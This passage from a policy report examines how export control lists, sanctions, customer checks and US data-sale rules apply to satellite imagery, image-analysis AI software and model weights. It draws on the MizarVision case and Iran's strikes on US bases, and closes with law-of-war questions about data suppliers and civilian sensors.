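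Some entries cover the equipment that processes a sensor's output. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists under 6A001 programmable processors specially designed to work in real time with towed hydrophone arrays, which are strings of underwater microphones pulled behind ships. The entry describes the processor's functions, such as combining the microphones' signals to detect sound from one direction.

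Measurable thresholds go out of date, but officials can tighten or loosen them. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the licence requirements for certain cameras, citing their commercial availability worldwide and US relations with close allies. The same rule added entry 6A293 for some cameras that the control list had not covered. Under US satellite licensing, officials lack this flexibility with existing licensees.

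### Why most datasets fall outside

The EAR cover physical goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce, use or repair an item. Other information is outside the regulations. A blueprint for a thermal camera is technology, but on a plain reading a thermal image of an airfield is not, even if the camera that took it needed a licence, because the image shows where the aircraft are rather than how to build or operate something. A cautious seller may still treat the image as EAR99. The regulations also explicitly exclude printed maps, atlases and hydrographic charts.

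Labels and documentation are less clear, because a developer does need them to build a detector. Two broad exclusions usually make the question unimportant.

The first exclusion is for published material. Unclassified technology and software are no longer subject to the regulations once they are available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Material available through a subscription that anyone can buy also counts. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the current text of the rule, extends the exclusion to a "computer-readable dataset" or "imagery" that a researcher sends to journal reviewers or conference organisers, provided the researcher intends it to become public if they accept it.

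The second exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. It applies only to software and technology, so a laboratory may still need a licence to take a listed camera abroad. It also depends on researchers' freedom to publish. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its staff that they lose the exclusion if they agree to let a sponsor approve publication or to restrict the research team by citizenship. A sponsor may still check drafts for its own confidential information.

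A university that posts labelled satellite images for anyone to download and share does not need an export licence, whether the images show wheat or fighter aircraft. Publishing the dataset removes the licence requirement without any official having to agree.

Holders who restrict access to their data can take on export obligations that they would avoid by publishing it. Suppose the owner of an archive of labelled airfield images gives it only to researchers whose identity it has checked. The archive is then not published, so any technology or software in it becomes subject to the EAR. That material would probably be EAR99, so most recipients would not need a licence, but the owner would have to watch for prohibited ones. The regulations state explicitly that research results lose their exclusion once the researcher decides to keep them restricted.

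It is harder to tell whether a model counts as published when its licence restricts use. OlmoEarth's licence lets anyone share the model but restricts military uses. A lawyer could argue that the model still counts as published, because the licence limits only how people use the file and not whether they pass it on. A licence that forbade passing the file to armies would be harder to defend as unrestricted. A developer who wants to stay clear of export rules therefore has some reason to attach no conditions, even though a security official would want them.

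### ECCN 0D521

On January 6, 2020, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 0D521, for software that helps people train AI to find objects in satellite images. The law firm Akin Gump called it the first dual-use control explicitly for a kind of AI software in *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020).

The entry applied to geospatial software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI that recognises patterns by passing small filters across an image. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), a program needed all four of these features:

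1. Its graphical interface lets the user pick out objects in images or point clouds, which are sets of measured points in space, and so collect examples of what to find and what to ignore.
2. It adjusts the examples of the wanted object to a common scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network on both sets of examples.
4. It uses the network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns.

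An analyst using such a program could outline 200 parked fighter aircraft in images. The software would then rotate them to face the same way, learn their shape and search thousands of other images for more.

The entry covered only software with all four features, so a developer could avoid it by removing one. A version that reads outlines from a file, with no interface for drawing them, lacks the first feature. Many programs learn to recognise aircraft at any angle by training on rotated copies of each example instead of bringing the examples to a common rotation, so they arguably lack the second. A developer could also replace the convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. None of these changes would make the program much less useful to an army.

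The entry also left out other parts of the process. A finished detector that a customer ran on new images without training it was not covered, because it lacked the third feature. The labelled images were not covered either, because they were not software. Akin Gump noted that the control excluded the technology for developing the software and any equipment that used the software.

Yet the wording could also have covered many technologies that nobody was worried about. The bureau did not define "geospatial" or "rotational patterns", or explain what threat had prompted the rule. Akin Gump's lawyers asked whether the rule might apply to laser scanners on cars, security cameras on buildings or location-tagged panoramic phone videos. They also asked whether most image-recognition software works by comparing an object from different angles.

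Companies whose product did match needed a licence to export it to every country but Canada, and the only exception was for the US government's own use. Showing the source code to a foreign colleague inside the United States also counted as an export. The company needed a licence for this even if the colleague had written the code, unless the colleague was Canadian, a permanent resident or otherwise protected.

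The list of features is so oddly specific that it reads like a description of one product. Akin Gump explained that officials generally find candidates for this kind of control when a company asks them to classify something new. That may have happened here, although the bureau has not confirmed it. If so, the entry fit the product that prompted it, and competitors could see from it which features to avoid.

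### From 0D521 to EAR99

The number 0D521 belongs to a series that the bureau created in 2012 for items it wants to control before it has given them a permanent classification. The Federal Register (2013) listed source code for developing fly-by-wire controls, the electronics that carry a pilot's commands to an aircraft's wings and tail, under the same number. Each listing lasts a year, and the bureau can extend it twice if the United States has asked other countries to adopt the same control.

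In this case the United States put its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. The pandemic stopped the group from meeting in 2020, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) gives this as the reason for the first extension of the listing. The bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the listing again, to January 6, 2023, because members had held only limited talks in 2021 and had not discussed the proposal enough.

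The Under Secretary for Industry and Security could have kept the control after that only by determining that it served national security or foreign policy and publishing the decision. No such decision appeared, and the software became EAR99. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) had predicted in the first month that this would happen if Wassenaar did not adopt the control.

No other entry replaced the 0D521 control. In June 2026, the table in CustomsMobile's *Items Classified Under ECCNS 0A521, 0B521, 0C521, 0D521 and 0E521* still gave January 6, 2023, as the end date and showed no amendment since January 2022. The table describes its contents as items that appear nowhere else on the Commerce Control List. An exporter who finds 0D521 there could easily think the control is still in force, because the bureau leaves expired entries in place. For example, the table still lists an epoxy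 that hides components from X-rays, with an end date in 2016.

The public record does not show why Wassenaar never adopted the proposal. The group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so adoption was unlikely after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Officials may also have lost interest as AI methods advanced. As with temporary satellite licence conditions, the restriction ended at a deadline unless a senior official took responsibility for it.

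The control's effect on security is just as uncertain. The bureau has not published how many companies applied for licences under 0D521 or whether it refused any. Foreign developers could build the same software while the control was in force, because no other country had adopted it.

### Controls on AI models

In January 2025 the bureau tried to control the trained model itself. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned advanced chips, created entry 4E091 for model weights. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted models with freely available weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best of those, which amounts to a test of foreign availability.

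The threshold would have missed almost all AI built for satellite images. If the 512 graphics processors used for *TESSERA v2* each performed 400 trillion operations a second, they would have needed more than 15 years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule was meant for general models that could help with many tasks, and it did not cover the small specialised models that find aircraft.

The government abandoned the weights entry before anyone had to comply with it. Compliance was due by May 15, 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule, and the head of the bureau told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text stayed in the regulations, however, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. The bureau did not formally remove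 the entry, 4E091, until November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The same rule in effect dropped an entry for files and added one for hardware. The new control covers chips for data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, which officials can calculate from the chips' specifications.

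Between those events Commerce showed that it could restrict a model without writing a list entry for it. On June 12, 2026, it told the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Commerce lifted the restriction on June 30 after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

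An order of this kind is fast and needs no definition, because it names the product. But this one also cut off American customers it was not meant to affect. A company that runs a searchable archive of satellite images would likewise have to cut off everyone to comply if it did not know its users' nationalities, and it could not comply at all if it had already let people download the archive.

On October 16, 2026, China's government proposed a longer control list, covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict installing a listed model on computers abroad, but not letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Commerce's order to Anthropic, by contrast, did restrict remote use. China's commerce ministry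 said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The exemption resembles the US exclusion but may be narrower, since publishing software in the United States is usually enough to take it out of the regulations. The promise of simpler licensing suggests that a developer may need permission for a first release, and that only later users would benefit from the exemption.

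| Control | What it covers | Published work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0D521 | Image-analysis training tools with four features | Outside | Lapsed in January 2023 |
| 4E091 | Weights of the most powerful closed models | Outside | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 |
| Order to Anthropic | Two named models | The models were not public | Lifted after 18 days |
| China's draft | 23 AI technologies | Exempt if already public | Draft, with advance registration |

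### A camera, a program and an archive

Suppose a US company makes three products for counting wildlife and aircraft from above, none of them designed for a weapon. The first is an uncooled thermal camera that records 30 frames per second. The second is a program with all four of the 0D521 features. The third is an archive of half-metre satellite images of airfields in which experts have named every aircraft.

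| Question | Thermal camera | Labelling program | Labelled archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the munitions list cover it? | No | No | No |
| Would publication take it outside the rules? | No, it is hardware | Yes | Yes |
| Which Commerce entry matches? | 6A003 | None since January 2023 | None |
| Result if the company sells it privately | Licence needed for some destinations | EAR99 | EAR99 at most |
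| Result in 2021 | Licence needed for some destinations | Licence needed everywhere except Canada | EAR99 at most |

The camera is the easiest to classify because its data sheet gives the frame rate. If the company sold a version limited to 9 frames per second, it would fall under a less restrictive entry, 6A993. US rules could still apply to military equipment if a foreign manufacturer built the slower camera into it.

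Whether the company needs a licence to export the program depends more on the date than on the program's design. In 2021 it would have needed one to send the program to a laboratory in France. Since January 2023 it has not needed one for the same program. If the company had posted the code publicly, the control would not have applied even in 2021.

The archive takes the most judgement to classify, though it ends up with the fewest restrictions. The images are probably not technology. The labels arguably are, if a developer needs them to build a detector, but software of that sort is itself EAR99, so the labels could hardly be more restricted. If the company had prepared the archive for a particular weapon, such as a missile that recognises aircraft by shape, the labels could instead be technical data under the State Department's munitions rules. The makers' intent could therefore give two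 archives of the same pictures different legal status.

These answers assume an ordinary buyer. Sanctions and the newer US limits on data sales can change the result for any of the three products, depending on the recipient.

A foreign army that wanted to detect aircraft would probably find the archive the hardest of the three to replace. It could buy thermal cameras from many countries and write its own labelling tool, but the archive's expert labels would take much longer to make. Classification by list protects the cameras most strongly, although they matter least for this purpose.

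### Whether lists can work for data

The history of 0D521 and 4E091 supports the common view that control lists work for hardware but not for software and data. A camera is easier to control than a file because it cannot be copied, its frame rate is easy to test, and a customs officer can hold it at the border.

The United States has controlled some kinds of technical data for decades. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), if a foreign company uses or consults certain gas turbine engine technology in entry 9E003 when producing its own, the resulting technology stays under US jurisdiction, however small the American share. Certain computer files for making guns remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Most of the rules that exempt published work also do not apply to encryption.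 Encryption source code on a disk is subject to the EAR even though the same code printed in a book is not.

These examples show that an export control list can include data, and that a government can even withdraw the exclusion for published information. They do not show that the controls keep the data secret. Once a file for making a gun is online, imposing a legal duty on the person who posted it will not remove the copies.

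The controlled examples also differ from most geospatial data because each is tied to a particular object or function, such as making a turbine blade, producing a gun frame or scrambling a message. An official can read the file and decide whether it serves that purpose, and the answer will be the same next year and in another country. An image of an airfield, however, may be sensitive on the day of a deployment and harmless a month later. Its value depends on the place, the date and the buyer, none of which appears in a description of the file's format or resolution. Germany's satellite law requires the seller to check each request against those facts, which an export list does not do.

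Labelled training data keeps its value longer than a single image, and an entry could describe it in measurable terms, for instance as an unpublished collection showing more than 10,000 military vehicles, identified by type, at half-metre resolution or finer. Such an entry would be clearer than 0D521 but easy to avoid. A seller could divide the collection into sets of 9,000 vehicles, or label the vehicles by number and send the key separately. The bureau could write rules against both methods, as it already does for parts shipped as a kit, but each added rule would make the entry harder for an honest researcher to follow.

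Free speech law would limit a broader entry. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that nobody yet knows whether model weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections. Photographs have a stronger claim to protection than weights, so a rule against publishing labelled images would probably face a serious challenge.

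A control-list entry for unpublished, expert-labelled military imagery could therefore be useful, mainly because it would make companies think before selling such a collection abroad. It would not affect collections that are already public. The entry should describe what the labels reveal rather than how the software works, because developers changed their methods faster than Wassenaar members could discuss them.

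## Controlling who receives the data

The danger of a satellite image depends largely on who has it, but an export list does not identify recipients. A seller that knows its customers can sell an image of an air base to an insurer and refuse it to a hostile army. Governments can help by publishing sanctions lists, and the United States has banned sales of some location data to six countries. These controls burden ordinary users much less than withholding images from everyone. Their main weakness is resale, because a seller usually checks only the first buyer. In 2026 a Chinese company with no satellites of its own published detailed images of American bases, and nobody has shown publicly how it got them.

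### Checks before and after a sale

Before a sale, a company can check the customer's name, owners and country against sanctions lists and ask what the images are for. The reseller Apollo Mapping now asks clients who want images of sensitive regions to send the area and a description of their project. Customers can invent a description, but a pattern of orders is harder to disguise, so a company has reason to call a customer who claims to study crops but orders new images of six airfields every morning.

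An operator's contract can forbid the customer to share the images or use them for military purposes, but it binds only the companies that sign it. An American operator might sell an image to a European distributor, which sells it to a reseller in the Gulf, which sells it to an analysis company in China. The operator can require the distributor to pass its terms down the chain, but proving a breach would require records from companies under three other legal systems.

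Some resellers advertise that they operate outside these rules. Xrtech, a Dubai company that says it works with a Chinese state-owned satellite operator, offers data from more than 130 satellites "with no export license delays", according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. Others hide where their images come from, which a check that relies on the reseller's paperwork would miss. The Russian company Novyy Kosmos sold radar images from satellites it called Okulus-01 and Okulus-02. *Flying under the radar* (Hendrickx, 2026) identifies them as two Chinese satellites. The company then deleted the details from its user guide.

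After a sale, the operator can look for its images in places where they should not be. Satellite images are easier to trace than most files because the angles of buildings and shadows help show where the satellite was, and the orbits of many satellites are public. The operator can also compare a published image with its own archive. These methods identify the satellite but not the customer who passed the image on. To identify the customer, the operator would need to hide a different mark in each customer's copy, and an analyst who crops and relabels the image might destroy the mark.

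### What MizarVision published

MizarVision, formally Meentropy Technology (Hangzhou), is an AI company founded in 2021. It holds a certificate that companies need to supply China's armed forces, though it is not part of them, according to a Washington Post report republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. In February 2026, as American forces gathered near Iran, the company posted images on social media of Ovda Air Base in Israel, Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia and al-Udeid in Qatar, with the aircraft counted and named. It also tracked the aircraft carriers Gerald R. Ford and Abraham Lincoln on their way to the region.

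Duveiller (2026) recounts in *Vers un renseignement spatial accessible à tous*, a study for the French institute Ifri, that on February 27, the day before the war began, MizarVision published an image showing where dozens of American aircraft were parked at Prince Sultan Air Base. Iran attacked the base less than 48 hours later and fatally wounded an American soldier. MizarVision continued to post during the war, including maps of bomber flights from a British air base.

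MizarVision's product is a commercial example of aggregation. Its software finds and labels aircraft, hangars, fuel depots and missile batteries in satellite images. The company fills the gaps between images by adding the positions that ships and aircraft broadcast, and sources such as webcams. If an image shows a refuelling aircraft on the ground in the morning, flight signals may show where it went that afternoon, and repeated flights may reveal where it meets the bombers it refuels. The company boasted on its website that it had "exposed" the refuelling patterns of US carrier groups in this way.

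A person in China's private defence industry told the Post that the company had no real-time access to American images. The person thought the company's advantage was that it used the data to follow the US military specifically, which Western companies do not usually do. Western companies also sell software that finds aircraft, so the advantage this person described was a choice of subject rather than a technical breakthrough.

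The accuracy of the posts is hard to judge. Duveiller calls their precision surprising, but The Wall Street Journal could not verify the company's claims. MizarVision also said it had seen the American build-up "months in advance" of the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, although analysts say the operation surprised Beijing. A young company looking for customers has a reason to exaggerate. Some of the posts were probably still accurate enough to help an attacker, who needs only a correct position for the target aircraft.

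### Where the images came from

MizarVision does not say which satellite took each picture. A representative told the South China Morning Post that the company used both Western and Chinese commercial sources. Hu Bo directs a Peking University research centre and follows US forces in the South China Sea. He told Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, that he was "100% sure" the February images came from American and European satellites. He had compared the images' timestamps and viewing angles with published satellite orbits, and thought their resolution also suggested Western satellites.

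| Possible source | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vantor | Some posted images appeared to be Vantor's, according to the Post | Vantor says it sells no images to Chinese entities |
| Airbus | Some posted images appeared to be Airbus's; a congressional simulation found that its satellites could have taken one | Airbus denies the allegation |
| Planet | Chinese state media had reported earlier use of its images | Planet says MizarVision is not a client and that none of its wartime posts used Planet images |
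| Chang Guang, a Chinese operator | An American researcher understands that MizarVision buys many of its images | Hu's analysis of the February images |

These accounts can all be true if they concern different images. Vantor's and Airbus's statements do not rule out resale, because a company can refuse every Chinese customer and still have its images reach China through someone else.

On April 13 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about Airbus. He said there was a "high likelihood" that Airbus had provided MizarVision with images of US forces before the war. He wanted an assurance that the company had stopped, and argued that it should withhold images voluntarily, as Planet had.

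Moolenaar's main evidence was a simulation concerning one MizarVision image of Prince Sultan Air Base. A satellite specialist simulated four Airbus satellites over 48 hours and looked for times when a satellite was in position and could point its camera at the base in enough daylight. The specialist found two daily windows of about ten hours each in which at least one satellite met all three conditions.

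This shows that Airbus could have taken the picture, but is weak evidence that it did. The base has about eleven and a half hours of daylight in late February, so a ten-hour window rules out little except the night. A satellite in low orbit also stays in view of one place for only minutes at a time, so the windows presumably contain long gaps. A better test would match the angles in the picture to a single satellite at a single moment, but Moolenaar's account of the simulation does not report such a match.

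Hu's case for ruling out other suppliers is also weak. He argued that Chinese satellites cannot record details smaller than a metre, but by 2023 NOAA's list of foreign suppliers already included Chinese images with a resolution of 0.30 metres. He accepted Planet's denial and did not explain why he had ruled out Vantor. Pekingnology later wrote in its commentary on the letter that the committee had "independently corroborated" Hu's finding, but the letter cites Hu as evidence, so the two are not independent.

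The letter then traces business links between Airbus and MizarVision. Airbus has a joint venture in Beijing with a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chang Guang bought data services from that institute in 2021 and reportedly supplies images to MizarVision. None of these links shows that an Airbus image went to MizarVision. The reported supply from Chang Guang weakens the argument, since it gives MizarVision a Chinese source.

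An Airbus spokesperson denied the allegations in Defense One's *US must adjust to Iran’s use of commercial satellite photos* (2026) and said the company complied with sanctions and export controls. Fox News' *Satellite images may have tipped off Iran before US base attack* points out that Moolenaar did not establish how MizarVision obtained the images or whether Airbus supplied them directly.

MizarVision may not have needed to buy every image. Newsgd's *Does a Chinese company disclose U.S. military information*, a Chinese rebuttal, argues that Western accounts had already circulated the originals. The article gives no examples and is not neutral, but Reuters did distribute a Planet image, taken on February 21, of aircraft at Prince Sultan. Once news organisations had that image, customer checks could not have kept it from MizarVision.

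### Iran's other sources

On March 27 Iran hit Prince Sultan again, wounding at least 12 American service members and destroying the E-3 early-warning aircraft. Moolenaar noted that MizarVision had labelled seven E-3s at the base a month earlier. A month-old picture could not show where an E-3 stood on the day of the strike, but MizarVision had posted newer images of the base in the meantime. Khomenko's *China’s AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns* summarises an ABC News report that officials at the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using the company's data. The officials' evidence is not public.

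Iran may also have had a much better source of imagery, a satellite it could direct itself. In April the Financial Times described leaked Iranian military documents in an investigation that The Irish Times republished as *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026). According to the documents, the Guards' Aerospace Force agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of TEE-01B, a Chinese satellite already in orbit. Its resolution is about half a metre, compared with about 5 metres for the Guards' best previous satellite.

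The Earth Eye sold the satellite, describing it as a tool for farming, ocean monitoring and emergencies. The company launches satellites in China and hands them over to foreign customers once in orbit. Duveiller treats the company's links to the Chinese government as established, but Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports* says Beijing dismissed the account as untrue.

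The deal also let the Guards use ground stations that another Chinese company, Emposat, runs in several countries. Logs in the documents show that TEE-01B photographed Prince Sultan on March 13, 14 and 15, around the time of an earlier attack that damaged aircraft there. Iran could therefore pick its targets before a strike and check the damage afterwards, without waiting for MizarVision to post anything. Emposat said it did not know of any Iranian use of its stations.

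Iran had a further route to satellite images, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of June 10. An Iranian state body, the Center for Innovation and Technology Cooperation, had bought them to support strikes. The department said that in late March the center discussed with Iran's intelligence ministry which parts of a site housing US forces to hit, and that an attack there soon afterwards injured Americans. It did not name the site, but the description fits the March 27 attack on Prince Sultan. If that was the site, Iran was choosing particular points inside the base, which suggests that it had images made for the purpose. It may also have used MizarVision's posts.

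### The sanctions of May 8

On May 8 the United States imposed sanctions on all three Chinese companies under an executive order on Iran's conventional weapons. The U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of that date accuses them of different things:

| Company | Role in the market | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| MizarVision | Analyses other companies' images | Published open-source images detailing US military activity |
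| The Earth Eye | Sells satellites in orbit | Provided satellite images to Iran |
| Chang Guang | Operates more than 150 satellites | Collected images of US and allied bases to support Iranian requests |

The accusation against MizarVision is the most unusual. The department sanctioned it under a provision for those who provide services or assistance to Iran, but the only conduct it described was publishing images. Newspapers had published satellite images of the same bases. MizarVision's images were more dangerous than most because they were recent and each aircraft was labeled, but the department did not say when publishing such images becomes assistance to an army, which could matter to a Western research group that labels aircraft in public images.

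Sanctions freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. Every image seller can also check whether a customer has been sanctioned. Even a distributor outside the United States that might have accepted MizarVision as a customer in April would be taking a legal risk by doing so in June if its payments passed through American banks.

MizarVision, which sells intelligence on American forces, used the sanctions notice as publicity to recruit staff. Liu reports in *Chinese company that tracked US bombers over Iran wears sanctions with pride* that two days after the announcement, the company posted its job openings next to a screenshot of the notice and told applicants that it tended to "accept with a grin and keep charging forward".

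The sanctions will probably have little practical effect, according to China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*. Chinese rules from 2021 let the government tell companies to disregard foreign sanctions, and both MizarVision and Chang Guang continued to operate publicly as before. The May sanctions list did not include Emposat, although Iran could hardly have used TEE-01B in the way the documents describe without Emposat's stations.

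Chang Guang's history supports this pessimism. The United States had already sanctioned it in 2023 for allegedly supplying images to the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The State Department now accuses it of having since helped Iran and the Houthis in Yemen. Chang Guang has denied helping hostile groups. If the accusations are true, more than two years of sanctions did not stop a company that has its own satellites. Sanctions should work better on MizarVision because it depends on other companies for its images, but only if those companies know where the images end up.

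### What the case shows about resale

How an image reached its publisher matters more than the publisher's nationality. Reporters first took MizarVision's posts as evidence of what Chinese satellites could do, while Moolenaar took them as evidence of what Airbus had sold. Both were guessing, because no outsider could see the chain of sales. A rule requiring sellers to record each resale could have shown within days where the images came from.

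Applying such a rule to every image would be too burdensome, but few images need it. Each resale takes time, so an image that has passed through several companies is less useful against targets that move. Governments could require records only for images that show military sites and are less than, say, two weeks old, and exempt the large trade in archived images. The rule would still not cover Chinese operators or anyone who copies an image from a newspaper.

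Duveiller doubts that any such control will last. France already has a state secretariat that controls the release of images, but she expects only the sharpest military satellite images to remain controllable in the long run. She is probably right about states as well connected as Iran. Fewer suppliers are willing to deal with smaller groups, so checks on customers may still slow those groups down.

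### The US ban on selling location data

The Justice Department's Data Security Program, in Part 202 of the federal justice regulations, bans certain sales of personal data to whole countries instead of listed companies. Foreign governments can buy such data through ordinary commercial deals and, in the department's view, use it against the United States. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The ban also covers companies based in those countries, foreign companies that they own at least half of, and foreigners who live there or work for them.

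Most of the bans apply only above a volume threshold, counted over 12 months. The threshold is 100 people for human genomes, 10,000 people for health or financial records, and 1,000 US devices for precise location data, which places a person or device to within 1,000 metres. The same rules apply if names are removed or the records are encrypted.

The rule sets no threshold for 736 areas, including military sites, that it lists by their coordinates. A US company may not sell a country of concern even one precise location record from inside them. One phone can reveal more about an army than a thousand phones in a shopping district, because a phone that spends its nights at a barracks and its days at a radar station can reveal a soldier's job.

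A data analysis company in Hangzhou might offer to buy some users' location records from a US company that runs a weather app.

| Proposed sale | Result under Part 202 |
|---|---|
| 600 phones, none in a listed area | Allowed, because the total is under the threshold |
| 600 different phones, to the same buyer four months later | Banned, because the total is now 1,200 |
| One phone, recorded inside a listed area | Banned |
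| 5,000 phones, to an unconnected company in Singapore | Allowed if the contract forbids resale to countries of concern |
| A half-metre satellite image of a listed area, to the Hangzhou company | Probably outside the rule, because it does not locate a person or a personal device |

Adding up repeated sales prevents a single seller from evading the rules by dividing a large dataset into small ones. Three unrelated companies could still each sell the same buyer data from 900 phones, giving it data from 2,700 in all.

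In the Singapore sale, the weather company must put the ban on resale into the contract and report any breach it learns of, but it is not responsible for everything its customer does. If it turns the Hangzhou company away, it must report that too. Gibson Dunn (2025) explains that this duty applies to all US persons, not only to companies that regularly handle such data. Officials can use the reports to see who is trying to buy what, including buyers who will try another seller next.

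The rule took effect on April 8, 2025, with limited enforcement for 90 days, and further duties on checking and security followed on October 6, according to Warner Norcross + Judd's *Avoid the October Surprise* (2025). Violations can bring civil or criminal penalties. In May 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Security* page still listed Part 202 as current. The only amendment listed was a correction from April 2025, and the guidance was last updated in September 2025.

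The rule would not have affected MizarVision, whose product was pictures of aircraft, and it would not cover the labelled airfield archive, which contains no personal data. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that US companies are selling AI training data to Chinese laboratories and that officials can stop them with existing law. Part 202 can help officials do this only where the training data records people or their devices.

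Its design could still serve as a model for controlling images. A government could list sensitive places and require permission to sell recent images of them to named countries, while leaving all other sales unrestricted. The main objection is that the list would have to be public for sellers to follow it, so an enemy could use it to learn which places matter. This would do little harm to a large air base but serious harm to a hidden site, so the list should include only places that are already widely known.

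### When supplying data becomes part of an attack

In wartime, a company's choice of customer can also affect whether its own staff are lawful targets. Under the law of war, armed forces may attack civilians only while those civilians are directly participating in the fighting. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a test for direct participation. An act must meet all three conditions:

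- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm a side's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people and things that the law protects.
- **Direct causation.** The harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an essential part.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The act's purpose is to support one side by harming the other, whatever the person's private motives.

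Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026), by Raoul Cardellini Leipertz, applies the test for direct participation in hostilities to satellite companies. Publishing images openly, giving a broad picture of a conflict or documenting damage after a strike will often fall short of direct participation. Sending a force targeting information for a specific attack may qualify.

An analyst who posts a labelled image of Prince Sultan on social media may well help an attacker, but someone else has to find the image, choose a target and plan the strike, so causation is indirect. The post's purpose may also be to advertise the company rather than to help either side. Even if the picture is the same, an analyst who messages a missile unit that an aircraft has just parked at a given spot, so that the unit can fire at it, probably meets all three conditions.

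A subscription is harder to classify. A company might send an army new images of ten bases every morning without knowing which of them the army will attack. Under the Red Cross test, that looks more like general support for the war than part of a specific attack. The United States takes a broader view, in which direct participation can include acts that effectively contribute to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat. A daily service might then count even if nobody could link a particular image to a particular strike.

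The broader view is risky for the United States, whose forces are among the largest users of commercial images. If the United States can treat a Chinese supplier's staff as participants in hostilities, an enemy can make the same argument about American staff who send images straight to military terminals. The Red Cross test protects more of these people, but it also leaves an army unable to act against civilians whose regular help to its enemy is hurting it.

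The State Department could sanction MizarVision for assistance related to the use of weapons without showing that its staff took a direct part in any attack, so the sanctions do not establish that the staff can lawfully be attacked. Civilians who take a direct part lose their protection only while they do so, and in case of doubt an attacker must treat them as civilians. Their office does not become a target merely because they work there.

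### When a civilian sensor becomes a lawful target

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets a separate test for objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. The test applies to any civilian sensor, whether in orbit, at sea or on a road, so a sensor does not become a military objective merely because it could be useful to an army.

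Whether destroying a satellite offers a definite advantage depends partly on the size of its fleet. Chang Guang operates more than 150 satellites, which together can pass over a place up to 40 times a day, according to Chinese state media. Destroying one would remove about one pass every four days on average, which would hardly count as a definite advantage. Losing TEE-01B would matter more because Iran has few other satellites that capture comparable detail. If the Guards were using it to choose targets, it probably met both parts of the test, even though a Chinese company had described it as a civilian satellite.

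An attacker must then weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Leipertz argues that losing a service is not in itself such harm, but that planners must consider whether the loss is likely to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage. Destroying a satellite that also supplies flood warnings could therefore be unlawful in the rainy season, even if the satellite is a military objective. Where possible, the attacker should disable only the part the enemy is using, for instance by blocking the enemy's connection to the satellite.

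Ground stations are easier to attack than satellites, but many are in countries that are not at war. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told the Financial Times that this was part of TEE-01B's appeal to Iran, because the United States and Israel could bomb Iran's own stations. Selling satellite services to one side does not automatically make the seller's country a party to the war. A 1907 treaty on neutrality did not require neutral states to stop warring armies from using private telegraph cables, but lawyers disagree about how far satellite images are comparable.

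The Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and continuously supervise their companies' activities in space, so China cannot treat The Earth Eye's sales as a purely private matter. Leipertz wants governments to write wartime conditions into satellite licences instead of leaving companies to improvise. A condition that let a government cut off one customer's access would be far safer than an attack on the satellite, and the satellite's other users would keep their data.

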